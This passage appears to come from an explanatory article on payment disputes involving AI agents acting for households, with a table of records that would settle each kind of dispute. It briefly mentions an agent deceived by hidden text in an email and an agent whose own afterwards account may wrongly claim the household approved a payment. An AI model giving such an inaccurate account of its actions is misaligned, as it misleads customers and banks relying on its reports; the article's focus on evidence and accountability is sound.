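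Direct debit customers have the same temptation to make false claims, yet the system still works, partly because the biller can sue a customer who does so. An agent can also leave better evidence than a paper mandate, so the bank could use its records to decide how to handle each claim. It could immediately refund a payment that went to an unlisted account or exceeded a cap. For a payment within the limits, it could credit the customer provisionally and reverse the credit if it found evidence that the customer had asked for the payment.

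The evidence needed depends on the failure.

| Dispute | Records that would help | Who should hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Thief used the credential | The device or key behind each payment, and the time when the customer reported the theft | Bank and agent provider |
| Fraudster deceived the agent | The original email with any hidden text, and every change to the payee list | Agent provider and customer |
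| Agent overpaid the biller | The bill, the payment request and the limit in force | Biller and bank |
| Agent misread its instructions | The customer's exact words, what the agent did next and any approval screen | Agent provider and customer |

Goodwin advises agent providers to keep a record that establishes what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and says a voice prompt or ticked box is not enough. A provider should also record which version of the model it was running, because an update could change how the agent reads the same bill.

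An agent's own explanation is weak evidence. If it writes afterwards that the household approved the plumber's payment, it may be repeating its original mistake. The saved conversation and the request that reached the bank are more reliable, if nobody could have edited them. The customer should receive a copy of these records as each payment happens, so that the provider does not hold the only one.

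The parties should keep these records for at least as long as customers can claim. If a provider deleted conversations after 30 days, the household would lack its best evidence for most of the 13 months in which UK and EU customers can report an unauthorised payment.

Cancelling an agent's authority needs a record too. If the customer cancels in the bank's app, the bank can log the time and send a receipt. The customer then has the evidence that Wells Fargo asks for, and both sides can see whether a payment came before or after the cancellation.
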